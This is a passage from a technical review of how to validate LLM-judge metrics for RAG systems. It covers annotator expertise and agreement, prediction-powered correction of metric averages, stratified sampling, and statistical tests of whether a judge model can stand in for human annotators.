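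Reading the judge's intermediate outputs also revealed errors in the metrics that the researchers recommend. In one case, the judge extracted a sentence from the passage that answered the question, then decided the passage didn't support that sentence and gave a faithfulness score of 0. Two similar refusals to answer scored 0 and 1.

### What domain adaptation changed

The factual correctness metric probably separated right from wrong answers better after the generator was fine-tuned, perhaps because the fine-tuned model phrased its answers more like the references. The share of right answers among those with high scores rose from 0.87 to 0.96, and the share of wrong answers among those with low scores rose from 0.72 to 0.79. A generator that gave more right answers could explain the first increase, but on its own it would have lowered the second figure. A change of judge may also have contributed,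 since one results table lists the fine-tuned model as the judge, although the text calls it the generator.

When the model was given the wrong passage, fine-tuning lowered its average faithfulness from 0.71 to 0.58 but raised its factual correctness from 0.24 to 0.36. Roychowdhury and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model was answering from knowledge acquired in training, so the lower faithfulness scores were justified.

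### Dietitians, psychologists and lay people

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared a judge model with specialists and lay people in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, without retrieval. The judge, GPT-4, chose the better answer in each pair, as did ten registered dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and ten lay people per field.

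| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with specialists | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with the specialists only 60% to 64% of the time, which is poor because random choices would agree half the time. A team that used only lay annotators would have rated the same judge much higher. Szymanski and colleagues suspect that models' choices resemble lay people's because developers train the models on lay people's feedback.

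The difference is less certain than the reported significance (p < 0.0001) suggests. All the percentages for GPT-4 are multiples of 4, as they would be if each were a share of 25 questions. If so, the exact 95% intervals are 43% to 82% for the dietitians and 59% to 93% for the lay people. The study also compares each group with GPT-4 but doesn't compare the two groups with each other, so it doesn't show directly how often lay people miss what a specialist would notice.

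The specialists' written explanations are more informative. A dietitian rejected a misleading statement about carbohydrates, and a psychologist objected to an answer that suggested a diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to judge more detailed answers to be clearer, whereas the specialists often preferred short answers that wouldn't overwhelm a client.

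### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Few studies show the same RAG output to both specialists and non-specialists. In *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026), five people with a medical background and five without rated a RAG system's answers about diabetes. Average trust was 4.00 out of 5 in the first group and 4.02 in the second. But there were only 49 ratings, and similar averages don't mean that both groups trusted the same answers. Trust ratings are also impressions, which people can give without checking a source.

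*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found a clear difference between physicians' and lay people's ratings of chatbot answers, though the answers were produced without a RAG system. Five physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, and their ratings differed clearly between models. Ten lay people rated all the models favourably, with little difference between them. The two groups answered partly different questions, since the lay people rated qualities such as trust and ease of understanding. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand.

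Specialists aren't always stricter. In *When AI speaks like a specialist*, specialists in bowel disease rated the accuracy of answers at an average of 4.44 out of 5, while clinicians from other fields gave 3.96. More experienced evaluators don't always find more errors either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner found factual errors in 32 of 70 chatbot answers, an advanced evaluator in 23 of the same answers, and an expert in 39. Agreement between the three was only 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha.

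### Matching the annotator to the dimension

The job title matters less than what the annotator has to know to answer the question.

| Dimension | Suitable annotator |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | A trained, careful reader, or a specialist if the text is technical |
| Factual correctness with a sound reference answer | A careful reader, with a specialist for doubtful cases |
| Factual correctness without a reference | A specialist |
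| Context relevancy | Someone who knows what a full answer requires |
| Response relevancy | A user, or someone who works with users |

Checking faithfulness only requires comparing two texts, but even that takes skill. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd ratings of summaries with ratings by experts in summarisation, who had no special knowledge of the topics. On consistency, which is close to faithfulness, alpha with the experts was −0.35 for the crowd and 0.65 for the judge model Gemma 3. Measured against the crowd, Gemma 3's alpha would have been −0.32, and it would have looked useless instead of good.

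Careful readers may do nearly as well as specialists on ordinary text. Nakamura and colleagues recruited specialists with doctorates to check the researchers' labels of political texts. The specialists agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that language models labelled consistently, but 60% of the time on texts on which the models disagreed. The researchers' agreement fell similarly, while crowd workers agreed substantially less.

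Technical text is harder to read correctly. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) describes an answer that gave two hazard ratios, a measure of relative risk, as 1.37 and 1.38. The scorer took the second as an error, but the cited table listed both, one for each of two definitions of a major cardiac event. Someone who knew the field would have looked for the definitions. The study also found a p-value given as 0.057 where the source had 0.066, an error any attentive reader could catch.

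Even specialists find it harder to agree on factual correctness. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, 18 medical experts labelled the output of RAG systems and of the same models without retrieval. Alpha was 0.76 for whether a retrieved passage contained a required fact and 0.74 for whether the answer did, but only 0.51 for whether a statement was factual. Part of the gap may come from imbalanced labels, since most statements were factual.

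With a good reference answer, annotators can check facts by comparing texts. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the authors rated answers about statutes using an official answer and the relevant legal documents. They considered legal training unnecessary, and their ratings agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88.

Automated judges may agree less closely with specialists in medicine. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged answers against the same references, but their kappa was only 0.65. The experts focused on clinically important errors, while the model relied more on overlap with the reference. A lay annotator might also struggle to tell which departures from a reference are harmless.

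Subject specialists can still disagree about relevancy. Two clinicians in *Unlocking Electronic Health Records* (2026) rated ten RAG answers, and their averages were close for overall quality (4.30 and 4.20 out of 5) but further apart for relevance and conciseness (4.20 and 3.30). The right amount of detail depends on the reader. If engineers use the system, an engineer is the obvious annotator, but both patients and a clinician should rate answers meant for patients. Patients can say whether an answer addresses their question, and a clinician can notice if it omits a warning that patients wouldn't know to expect.

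### Labelling from memory, and labelling one's own system

When specialists judge faithfulness, they may mark a statement as supported because they recognise it as true, without finding it in the passage, as some TREC assessors apparently did. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* gives another reason for caution, since physicians' satisfaction with answers to medical questions did not correlate with the quality of the citations.

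It helps to ask specialists separately whether the passage supports the statement and whether the statement is true. A specialist who can record "true, but not in the passage" has less reason to mark an unsupported statement as supported. Developers can also use this combination of labels to identify answers that the model gave from memory, like those of Ericsson's fine-tuned generator.

People who built the system know its documents well, but they also know what it was supposed to answer. They may fill a gap in a vague answer without noticing, or recognise their own system and hope it does well. At Ericsson, specialists wrote the questions, but it is unclear from the paper whether they also judged the answers. Researchers can reduce the problem by mixing answers from several systems and hiding which system produced each one. They should also have an outsider label some of the same answers,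 and report the outsider's agreement with the insiders separately.

### Training and feedback

Annotators often disagree because of their instructions. *MEMERAG* (2025), a multilingual dataset for testing RAG metrics, first had three annotators assign detailed error types to sentences from ten RAG answers. Agreement was very low, and Gwet's AC1 was still only 0.45 with fewer labels. *MEMERAG* then had annotators choose a broad label (supported, not supported or challenging to determine) and then a specific error type, and gave them a flow chart.

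Discussing disagreements can also improve agreement between annotators. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), kappa and AC1 between two expert annotators rose by about 0.11 to 0.17 in the second round, after they had discussed their disagreements from the first. Items that annotators have discussed belong outside the annotated subset.

Annotators can also start to disagree more after training. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* trained six clinicians, then checked their agreement after every 30 conversations and gave them general feedback. Feedback on specific items would be riskier because it could push annotators towards the researchers' own view.

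How feedback reaches annotators may also matter. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups for about a year. IBM's own annotators were in direct contact with the researchers, while those at an outside service received all instructions and feedback through an intermediary. The IBM group spent more time on the task and produced better work, but the work was less varied and there was less of it. The groups also had different employers, and one was paid hourly and the other per task, so feedback may explain only part of the difference. Both groups wrote conversations with a RAG system instead of rating answers, so the result may not apply to labelling.

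### Annotators with no items in common

Training annotators doesn't replace measuring their agreement, which requires them to rate at least some of the same items. The two annotators in the RAGXplain study were trained and used the metric's own prompts as their rubric, but they had no items in common. Cohen and colleagues attribute the weaker result of the judge, GPT-5 mini, on answer relevancy (a τ of 0.65, against 0.95 for context recall) to the subjectivity of relevance, but showing this would require two people to rate the same answers.

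Another possible explanation is that the judge's scores left few differences to rank, since its average answer relevancy on this benchmark was 1.00 for one pipeline and 0.98 for another. One annotator may also have been stricter than the other. Pooling their ratings would then lower τ even if each ranked their own 50 records exactly as the judge did.

With the same 100 ratings per metric, the two annotators could have both rated 20 shared records and each rated 30 others. This would have reduced the number of different records from 100 to 80 but given at least a rough measure of agreement. For example, a correlation of 0.80 on 20 records has a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.92.

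Larger teams can have everyone rate a shared core of items and split the rest. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) had ten physicians rate a random core of 200 items. Nine of them divided the other 3,600, with two physicians per item, so each of the nine rated 1,000 items in total. The core shows whether anyone is unusually strict, and the pairs provide a check on the remaining items. The Polish exam study put 15 control items in each expert's set and removed one expert as an outlier based on them. With so few items, an expert could look like an outlier by chance, and removing an outlier automatically raises agreement, as it did in the crowd study.

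### What to report about annotators

"Expert annotators" can mean experienced clinicians, students or the developers themselves. A validation study should report:

- how many people labelled each item, and how many items they shared
- their training and experience in the subject, and in annotation
- who employed and paid them, and whether they helped to build the system or write the references
- what they could see, including passages, reference answers, system names and metric scores
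- the instructions, the training and any feedback during the work
- the time spent per item
- agreement for each dimension before discussion, and the reasons for removing anyone

*MedPAIR* (2025), a study of which sentences matter in medical exam questions, reports that its 36 physician trainees spent an average of 3.28 minutes per question. It also reports that 77.3% were at an advanced stage of training and 81.8% had passed the first US licensing exam. Those percentages match 17 and 18 people out of 22, so some of the 36 may not have given their background. Printing the counts next to the percentages would have made this clear.

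## Choosing which outputs to annotate and correcting the metric with them

Careful annotation is expensive, so a team can seldom pay for more than a few hundred labels. Many researchers use these labels only to show that a metric agrees with people, then report the metric's average for all outputs. The same labels can also correct that average. The metric scores every output, people label a subset, and the differences between the two on that subset show how far off the metric is. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues built a RAG evaluation tool on this idea in *ARES* (2023). Kim used it to calculate how many human reviews a study needs in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026).

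### Correcting an average with 100 labels

Suppose a metric marks each of 2,000 answers as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), and its mean is 0.88. People label a random 100 of the answers and call 80 of them faithful, a mean of 0.80. On those 100 answers the metric's mean is 0.87, so it is 0.07 too generous. The correction adds the average difference to the metric's overall mean:

corrected mean = metric's mean on all outputs + (people's mean on the subset − metric's mean on the subset)

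This gives 0.88 + (0.80 − 0.87) = 0.81. The result is slightly above the annotators' 0.80 because the metric's score was lower on the subset (0.87) than on the whole collection (0.88), which suggests that the subset contained slightly too many weak answers.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name, usually shortened to PPI. For a simple mean, PPI is the same as the difference estimator from survey statistics. The corrected mean is unbiased even if the metric is poor, as long as the labelled outputs are a random sample and nobody used them to build the metric. The correction improves only the average, and the metric still mislabels the same individual answers.

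The variance of the corrected mean has two parts:

variance = σ²(human − metric) / n + σ²(metric) / N

In the formula, n is the number of labelled outputs and N is the number of scored ones. The formula treats them as separate samples, which makes almost no difference here. Suppose that, among the 100 labelled answers, the metric passed nine that people rejected and rejected two that people accepted. The differences then have a variance of 0.105 and the metric's scores have a variance of 0.106, so the total is 0.105/100 + 0.106/2,000 = 0.0011. The 95% interval is 0.81 ± 0.065. The 100 human labels alone would give 0.80 ± 0.078, and it would take about 145 labels to match the narrower interval without the metric.

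The metric alone would give 0.88 ± 0.014, which looks far more precise but excludes the corrected estimate. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured this problem on machine translation data in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* Nominal 95% intervals from GEMBA alone, a metric that prompts a language model, contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

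If the metric hardly tracks people at all, the plain correction can make the estimate less precise than the human labels by themselves. The usual remedy is a weight, λ:

corrected mean = people's mean on the subset + λ × (metric's mean on all outputs − metric's mean on the subset)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the metric. The best value is roughly the covariance of the human and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores. In the example, this is 0.74, which narrows the interval slightly, to ±0.062.

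These intervals rely on large-sample approximations. If the metric happens to agree with the annotators on all 50 labeled outputs, the estimated variance of the differences is zero and the interval shrinks to almost nothing, even though the metric may well make mistakes on the other outputs.

### How many human reviews does a study need?

With the best λ and many scored outputs, the variance is approximately

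variance ≈ σ²(human) × (1 − R²) / n

where R² is the squared correlation between the metric's scores and the human ones. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule of thumb: the metric reduces the number of labels needed by a share of about R². A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves only a quarter of the labels. In the example above, R² is 0.39.

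Kim treats the problem as two-stage sampling. In the first stage a judge model rates every output, and in the second people rate a random part of them. The planning takes four steps:

1. Calculate n*, the number of human ratings the study would need without a judge model.
2. Estimate R² from earlier data.
3. Decide how many outputs, N, the judge model will rate.
4. Solve the variance formula for n, the number of human ratings.

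Rearranged, Kim's formula is

n = N / (1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²))

In Kim's main example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. Under the formula, people need to rate only 65 outputs if the judge model rates 2,000, and 93 if it rates 400. Having the judge model rate more outputs soon stops helping, because n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. The table applies the formula to other values of R².

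| R² | Human ratings needed (n* = 200, N = 2,000) | Minimum for any N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 182 | 180 |
| 0.3 | 145 | 140 |
| 0.5 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 20 |

Suppose the team wants an interval of ±0.05 for the 2,000 answers. Without the metric, it would need 0.16 × (1.96/0.05)² = 246 labels. Using the metric, with an R² of 0.39, it would need 158.

Kim derives these numbers from the formula and doesn't test them on real annotations. The main practical difficulty is the second step, because a small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of R². If Levy and colleagues' 50 answers were the pilot, the correlation of 0.83 between Ragas and one specialist would mean that the plan in the table needs 67 human ratings, but the confidence interval for that correlation gives a range of 42 to 102. Kim suggests using a deliberately low R² or calculating n for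 a range of R² values. The method also assumes that the human ratings are correct, so if the annotators are too lenient, the correction will move the average towards their inflated ratings.

Some judges save almost no human annotation. R² was practically zero for GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness labels on the ragR policy brief. *The RAT* (2026), which presents a statistical model for RAG evaluation, found that adding GPT-4o-mini judge labels to 200 human annotations hardly helped, because the judge passed too many bad outputs.

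R² also depends on what the team wants to estimate. Gao and colleagues show that when comparing two systems, the saving is the squared correlation between the systems' differences in human score and their differences in metric score on each question. A metric that measures only question difficulty could therefore save many labels when estimating one system's average, but none when comparing two systems. Annotators should also label both systems' outputs for the same questions, because using different questions for each system increased the variance in nearly every case in Gao and colleagues' data.

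### What ARES achieved with a few hundred labels

ARES trains its own judges on questions and answers that a language model, FLAN-T5 XXL, writes from the team's documents. Some of the answers are deliberately wrong. The judges are three copies of a small classifier, DeBERTa-v3-Large, one each for context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. They label each RAG system's outputs, and PPI corrects the averages using human labels. FLAN-T5 and DeBERTa are both from 2023 or earlier and far behind current models.

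For the main test, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems from each of six datasets so that they would know the systems' true order. They mixed good and bad passages or answers to give success rates from 70% to 90% in steps of 2.5 points. With 300 labels, ARES's rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.92 with the true order, against 0.83 for Ragas with GPT-3.5 as judge. Ranking the systems from labels alone also gave 0.83 but took 1,350 labels, 150 for each system, so ARES did better with 78% fewer.

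The researchers then varied the number of labels on three of the datasets. The averages below cover context relevance and answer relevance.

| Human labels | Average τ | Lowest and highest τ |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.94 | 0.89 and 1.00 |
| 300 | 0.91 | 0.83 and 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.83 and 1.00 |
| 150 | 0.83 | 0.72 and 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.44 and 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.44 and 0.94 |
| 25 | 0.56 | 0.44 and 0.89 |

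Saad-Falcon and colleagues call 150 labels the minimum. They count a τ above 0.9 as success, but only one of the six rankings reached it with 150 labels, compared with four with 400 labels.

It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the correction. ARES uses one set of labels for all systems, and adding the same number to every system's score can't change their order. Yet the paper reports a better ranking with PPI than without it in eight of twelve cases and a tie in the other four. The paper doesn't make clear what else changed. A shared correction is also accurate only if the judge's bias is the same for every system, and GPT-OSS 120B's bias differed between systems in the 2025 TREC track. A team that wants an unbiased score for each system needs labeled outputs from each.

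In a test on ten real RAG systems, the corrected intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time. They were 7.4 points wide on average for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, which is too wide to distinguish two versions of a system whose scores differ by a point or two.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested ARES's faithfulness estimates on two sets of answers that people had already checked against their sources, using 200 human labels for each set. ARES estimated that 47.8% of the answers in the first set were faithful and 83.5% in the second. The true figures were 45.8% and 85.9%. The first estimate was close even though ARES's judge labeled only 62.5% of the individual answers in that set correctly. But an estimate from the 200 human labels alone would have had a standard error of 3.5 points on the first set and 2.5 on the second, so errors of about two points don't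 show that the judge improved the estimates.

### Sampling by the metric's own verdict

A random sample of a good system's outputs contains few failures, so many researchers draw half of their annotation sample from outputs the metric flagged and half from those it passed. This uses the annotators' time efficiently, but the sample is no longer representative of the full collection.

Suppose a metric passes 900 statements and flags 100 as unsupported. Annotators check 50 of each and agree with 48 of the passes and 30 of the flags. In the sample, the metric caught 30 unsupported statements and missed 2, a recall of 30/32 = 0.94. But each checked pass represents 900/50 = 18 statements in the collection, and each checked flag represents only 100/50 = 2. The 2 missed statements represent 36, and the 30 correct flags represent 60, so the estimated recall for the whole collection is 60/96 = 0.63.

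| Measure | In the sample | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of statements that are unsupported | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Recall on unsupported statements | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Precision of the flags | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Raw agreement | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Precision stays the same because it involves only flagged statements, which all have the same weight. The corrected recall is very uncertain because it depends on two mistakes among 50 passed statements. The exact 95% interval for that error rate, 0.5% to 13.7%, would put recall between 0.93 and 0.33, even if the count of 60 correct flags were exact.

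For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (April 2026), Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three judge models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. One of them, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged between 3.8% and 6.0% of claims, depending on the subject. A random sample of 100 claims would have contained about five flagged ones, so the researchers gave two annotators samples of 102 and 101 claims, balanced by that judge's verdicts.

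The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that the second annotator found. The published figures imply that this annotator checked 51 claims the judge had flagged and 50 it had passed. If those 50 were a random draw, finding no mistakes among them is compatible with an error rate of up to 7.1% across all passed claims. The judge passed about 11,400 claims, so it could have missed about 800 unsupported ones, compared with roughly 500 that it correctly flagged. Its recall could therefore be as low as 0.38.

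The sample is also a weak test of GPT-5.2, another of the judges, which flagged two to three times as many claims as Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the additional flags must be on claims that Gemini 3 Flash passed, and the annotators saw very few of those. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello warn that the rates from a different balanced subset are not estimates for all claims. The same warning applies to the agreement figures.

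An even split isn't the best choice for every purpose. For an average, the most precise division, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group labels in proportion to

share of all outputs × standard deviation of the human labels in the group

For the 1,000 statements, this would put 78 of the 100 labels on passes and 22 on flags. Someone who mainly wants to know how many flags are false alarms should check more flags.

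### Question type, system, score or doubtful cases

Sampling by verdict is a kind of stratified sampling, in which the analyst divides the outputs into groups (strata) and samples randomly from each. Which groups to use depends on what the team wants to know.

| Choice of outputs | Most useful for | Unbiased average? |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from each question type | Results for each type, including rare ones | Yes, with weights |
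| Random draw from each system | Comparing systems | Yes, for each system |
| Random draw from each range of metric scores | A precise average from few labels | Yes, with weights |
| Mostly doubtful cases, with some confident ones | Sometimes a more precise average | Yes, if the chances are known |
| Only doubtful cases | Finding errors and improving the rubric | No |
| The first or most interesting outputs | Early development | No |

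An unbiased average requires every output to have a known chance of selection above zero. The analyst then weights each label by 1 divided by that chance. If a team labels only answers that the metric scores between 0.4 and 0.6, the answers it scores 0.95 have no chance of selection, and weighting can't show how many of them are wrong. Ratios such as recall have a small bias even with correct weights, but that bias shrinks as the sample grows.

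Grouping by question type makes the average more precise only if quality differs between types. Grouping by score usually works better, because a useful metric separates good outputs from bad ones. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines score groups with PPI, using a separate λ in each group. On a dataset of summaries labeled for faithfulness to their sources, 300 human labels with this method gave about as narrow an interval as 600 labels without a metric.

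Grouping answers by metric score before sampling them may make the correction almost unnecessary. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested both methods on data that included 19 question-answering systems, each with 1,000 answers that people had checked against the cited evidence. They sorted each system's answers into ten groups by metric score, sampled 250 in proportion to group size, and took the weighted average of the human labels. For most systems, the estimate from a simple random sample of the same size had 1.5 to 3 times the mean squared error. Adding even the best possible linear correction to the grouped sample reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%, because answers in the same group already have similar scores.

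Very small samples need fewer groups. One of Liu and colleagues' datasets had four task types, and dividing each into ten score groups made 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of those groups got only two labels each. Using five score groups per task type gave a more accurate average.

Kim's calculations also suggest modest gains from collecting more human ratings where the judge is weak. With two groups of 500 outputs and R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, the best division needs 94 ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of the ratings where the judge is already good. Sampling both groups at the same rate would need 102. Kim reports savings of at most 12.9% over equal-rate sampling.

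Directing more labels to doubtful cases can also backfire when those cases are chosen using the metric's own confidence. Liu and colleagues gave more labels to groups where the scores implied more uncertainty. The error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one system. That system's top group had scores close to 1, so the rule cut its labels from 25 to five, although people had accepted only 77% of those answers. For a RAG team, wrong answers with high scores are the mistakes most likely to reach users. Sampling in proportion to group size is safer unless earlier human labels show that the metric's confidence is justified.

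A pilot can provide such labels, but if you use its results to allocate the remaining labels, a simple average of all the labels is slightly biased. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the 19 systems, nominal 95% intervals from pooled labels contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time.

### Keeping tuning examples out of the validation set

Developers often improve a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels, rewriting the prompt and trying again. Suppose they test 20 prompts on the same 50 labelled answers, and every prompt would agree with people on 80% of new answers. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will agree with people on about 90% of the 50 by luck. Similar prompts tend to make the same mistakes, so the best score is usually inflated by less than this, but the bias is always upward.

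Reusing the labels also stops the correction from working. Suppose the team puts the 100 labelled answers from the first example into the judge's prompt. The judge then reproduces the human labels on those answers, with a mean of 0.80, but still gives the other 1,900 a mean of 0.88. The average difference on the subset is zero, so the formula makes no correction and returns about 0.88 instead of 0.81. The interval is also very narrow because the differences no longer vary.

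ARES has a mild form of this problem. Saad-Falcon and colleagues stopped training each judge when its error on the human validation set no longer improved, then used the same set for PPI. Choosing among a few stages of training leaks much less information than copying the labels into a prompt, so the effect was probably small. Still, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a judge that is independent of the labelled data.

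The simplest solution is to split the labels at random before any tuning, for example 100 for the prompt and 200 for validation and correction. All statements from one question belong in the same set. If there are too few labels to split, a team can use cross-fitting. It divides the labels into five parts, tunes the judge on four, measures the differences on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. Each round produces a slightly different judge, which also has to score the unlabelled outputs. If the developers change the prompt again after seeing the validation result, the validation labels become tuning data, and the next validation needs new ones.

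## Deciding whether a metric may replace an annotator

A team that has validated a metric often wants to know whether it can stop paying people to label outputs. To decide, researchers commonly compare the metric's correlation with the annotators' average rating to the correlation between two individual annotators. This comparison favours the metric, because an average of several ratings contains less random error than a single rating and is easier to match. Researchers may therefore wrongly conclude that a metric is better than a person when its correlation is higher.

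### Matching an average and matching a person

Suppose that the ratings of any two annotators correlate at ρ = 0.60. Each rating can be treated as the answer's quality, which all annotators perceive, plus an independent error of the annotator's own. If ratings have a variance of 1, quality accounts for 0.60 of it and error for 0.40. Averaging k ratings divides the error variance by k and leaves the quality part unchanged, so one more equally good annotator would have this correlation with the average:

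correlation with the average of k annotators = ρ / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If the correlation between any two annotators is ρ = 0.60, another annotator would correlate with the average of three annotators at 0.60 / √(0.60 + 0.40/3) = 0.70. A metric that correlates with that average at 0.65 therefore agrees with it less well than another annotator would, even though 0.65 is higher than the correlation between two annotators. For a metric that measured quality without error, the numerator would be √ρ instead of ρ.

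| Annotators in the average | One more annotator | Metric without error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

A metric can correlate more strongly with annotators' scores than two annotators correlate with each other. In the Orange study, Brabant used the correlation between two evaluators, 0.85, as the ceiling for the metrics, but he compared the metrics with the evaluators' average. A third evaluator of the same quality would have had a correlation of about 0.88 with that average, and an error-free metric would have reached about 0.96.

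*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) reports judge models that agreed with human ratings more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. The paper tested whether language models give different advice to users with different names. To check the judges, three people rated each of 198 answers from 1 to 5. The last two columns of the table come from the formulas above.

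| Quality rated | Two raters | Judge and average of three | Expected for one more rater | Expected for a judge without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technicality | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Abeliuk and colleagues suggest that the judges' figures are higher because averaging smooths out individual noise. By this calculation, averaging explains about half of the gap for technicality and a quarter for helpfulness. The judges may really have been more consistent than single raters, but for each quality the researchers reported the judge model that correlated best with the human ratings, which tends to inflate the result.

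### Leaving one annotator out

A fair comparison gives the metric and the person the same target. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a statistical test on this principle, the alt-test:

1. Leave out one annotator, say Anna. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who chose Anna's label and the share who chose the model's. For numerical ratings, use the root mean squared distance from the remaining annotators instead.
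2. Calculate how often Anna did at least as well as the model, and how often the model did at least as well as Anna. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract the model's share from Anna's to get her advantage. Use a one-sided t-test to check that it is smaller than a margin, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The recommended correction, the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, limits the expected share of false wins among the model's wins to 5%.
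5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Step 3 is a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the model is at most slightly worse than the person. An ordinary significance test would be unsuitable because, with few items, it may find no significant difference between a person and a poor model. Too few items make the model more likely to fail a non-inferiority test.

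Suppose Anna does better on 10 of 100 statements, the model does better on 6, and they tie on 84. Anna's advantage is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.04. With a margin of 0.15, t is (0.04 − 0.15) / 0.04 = −2.75 and p is about 0.004, so the model wins. With a margin of 0.10, t is −1.5 and p is about 0.07, so the model doesn't win.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because replacing more expensive people saves more. A margin of 0.2 is generous, since it lets a model win even if the expert leads it by somewhat more than 10 items in every 100. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset with a margin above 0.3, and almost none passed with a margin below 0.05. A team should therefore choose and justify its margin before it sees the results.

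The test needs at least three annotators, because with only two there is no group opinion to compare anyone with. It also usually needs 50 to 100 items, or 100 to 150 with a margin of 0.1. In experiments with six models from 2024 and ten datasets, at least one model passed on eight of the datasets with a plain prompt, and GPT-4o passed on six. Adding four examples to the prompt produced passes on a ninth, the SummEval collection of news summaries. No model passed on MT-Bench, where annotators compare chatbot conversations.

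### How a metric that finds no errors can pass

SummEval is the closest of the ten datasets to RAG evaluation, because experts rated each summary's factual consistency with its source. Of their ratings, 89% were the top score of 5. The small model Mistral 7B gave a 5 to 97% of summaries and won against all three experts, although its correlation with them was only 0.10. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.62 but gave a 5 to only 34%, and won against none of them. Mistral 7B passed the test because it gave the top score about as often as the experts did, even though its scores barely separated good summaries from bad ones.

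The same thing can happen with faithfulness labels. Suppose three annotators all mark the same 5 of 100 statements as unsupported, and a metric marks every statement as supported. Each annotator does better than the metric on 5 statements and ties on 95, an advantage of 0.05 with a standard error of 0.022. Even with the strictest recommended margin, 0.1, p is about 0.012 for each annotator, so the metric wins against all three although it found none of the unsupported statements.

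Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model which always gives the most common label could pass. Their remedy is to weight each item by the inverse of its label's frequency. The 5 unsupported statements then count as much as the 95 supported ones, each annotator's advantage rises to 0.50, and the metric fails. But the weighting reduces the effective sample size:

effective number of items = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

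Here the weights are 20 for unsupported statements and 1.05 for supported ones, so the 100 statements provide only about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. The team would need to annotate more unsupported statements to get a dependable result.

### Swapping one label in AltRA-Test

The alt-test also requires annotators to have many items in common, which is rare in crowdsourcing. The CrowdRAG-25 workers, for example, judged about 16 pairs each. Omar, Dror and colleagues, including all three creators of the alt-test, removed this requirement in *AltRA-Test* (November 2026). AltRA-Test needs at least three human labels per item, but it doesn't matter who gave them.

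1. Draw as many items as the dataset contains, with replacement.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels to form a human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one randomly chosen label with the model's, which gives a mixed panel.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for all the human panels together and for all the mixed panels together.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha, and add the margin.
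6. Repeat this hundreds of times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the draws.

The margin depends on how much people disagree:

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

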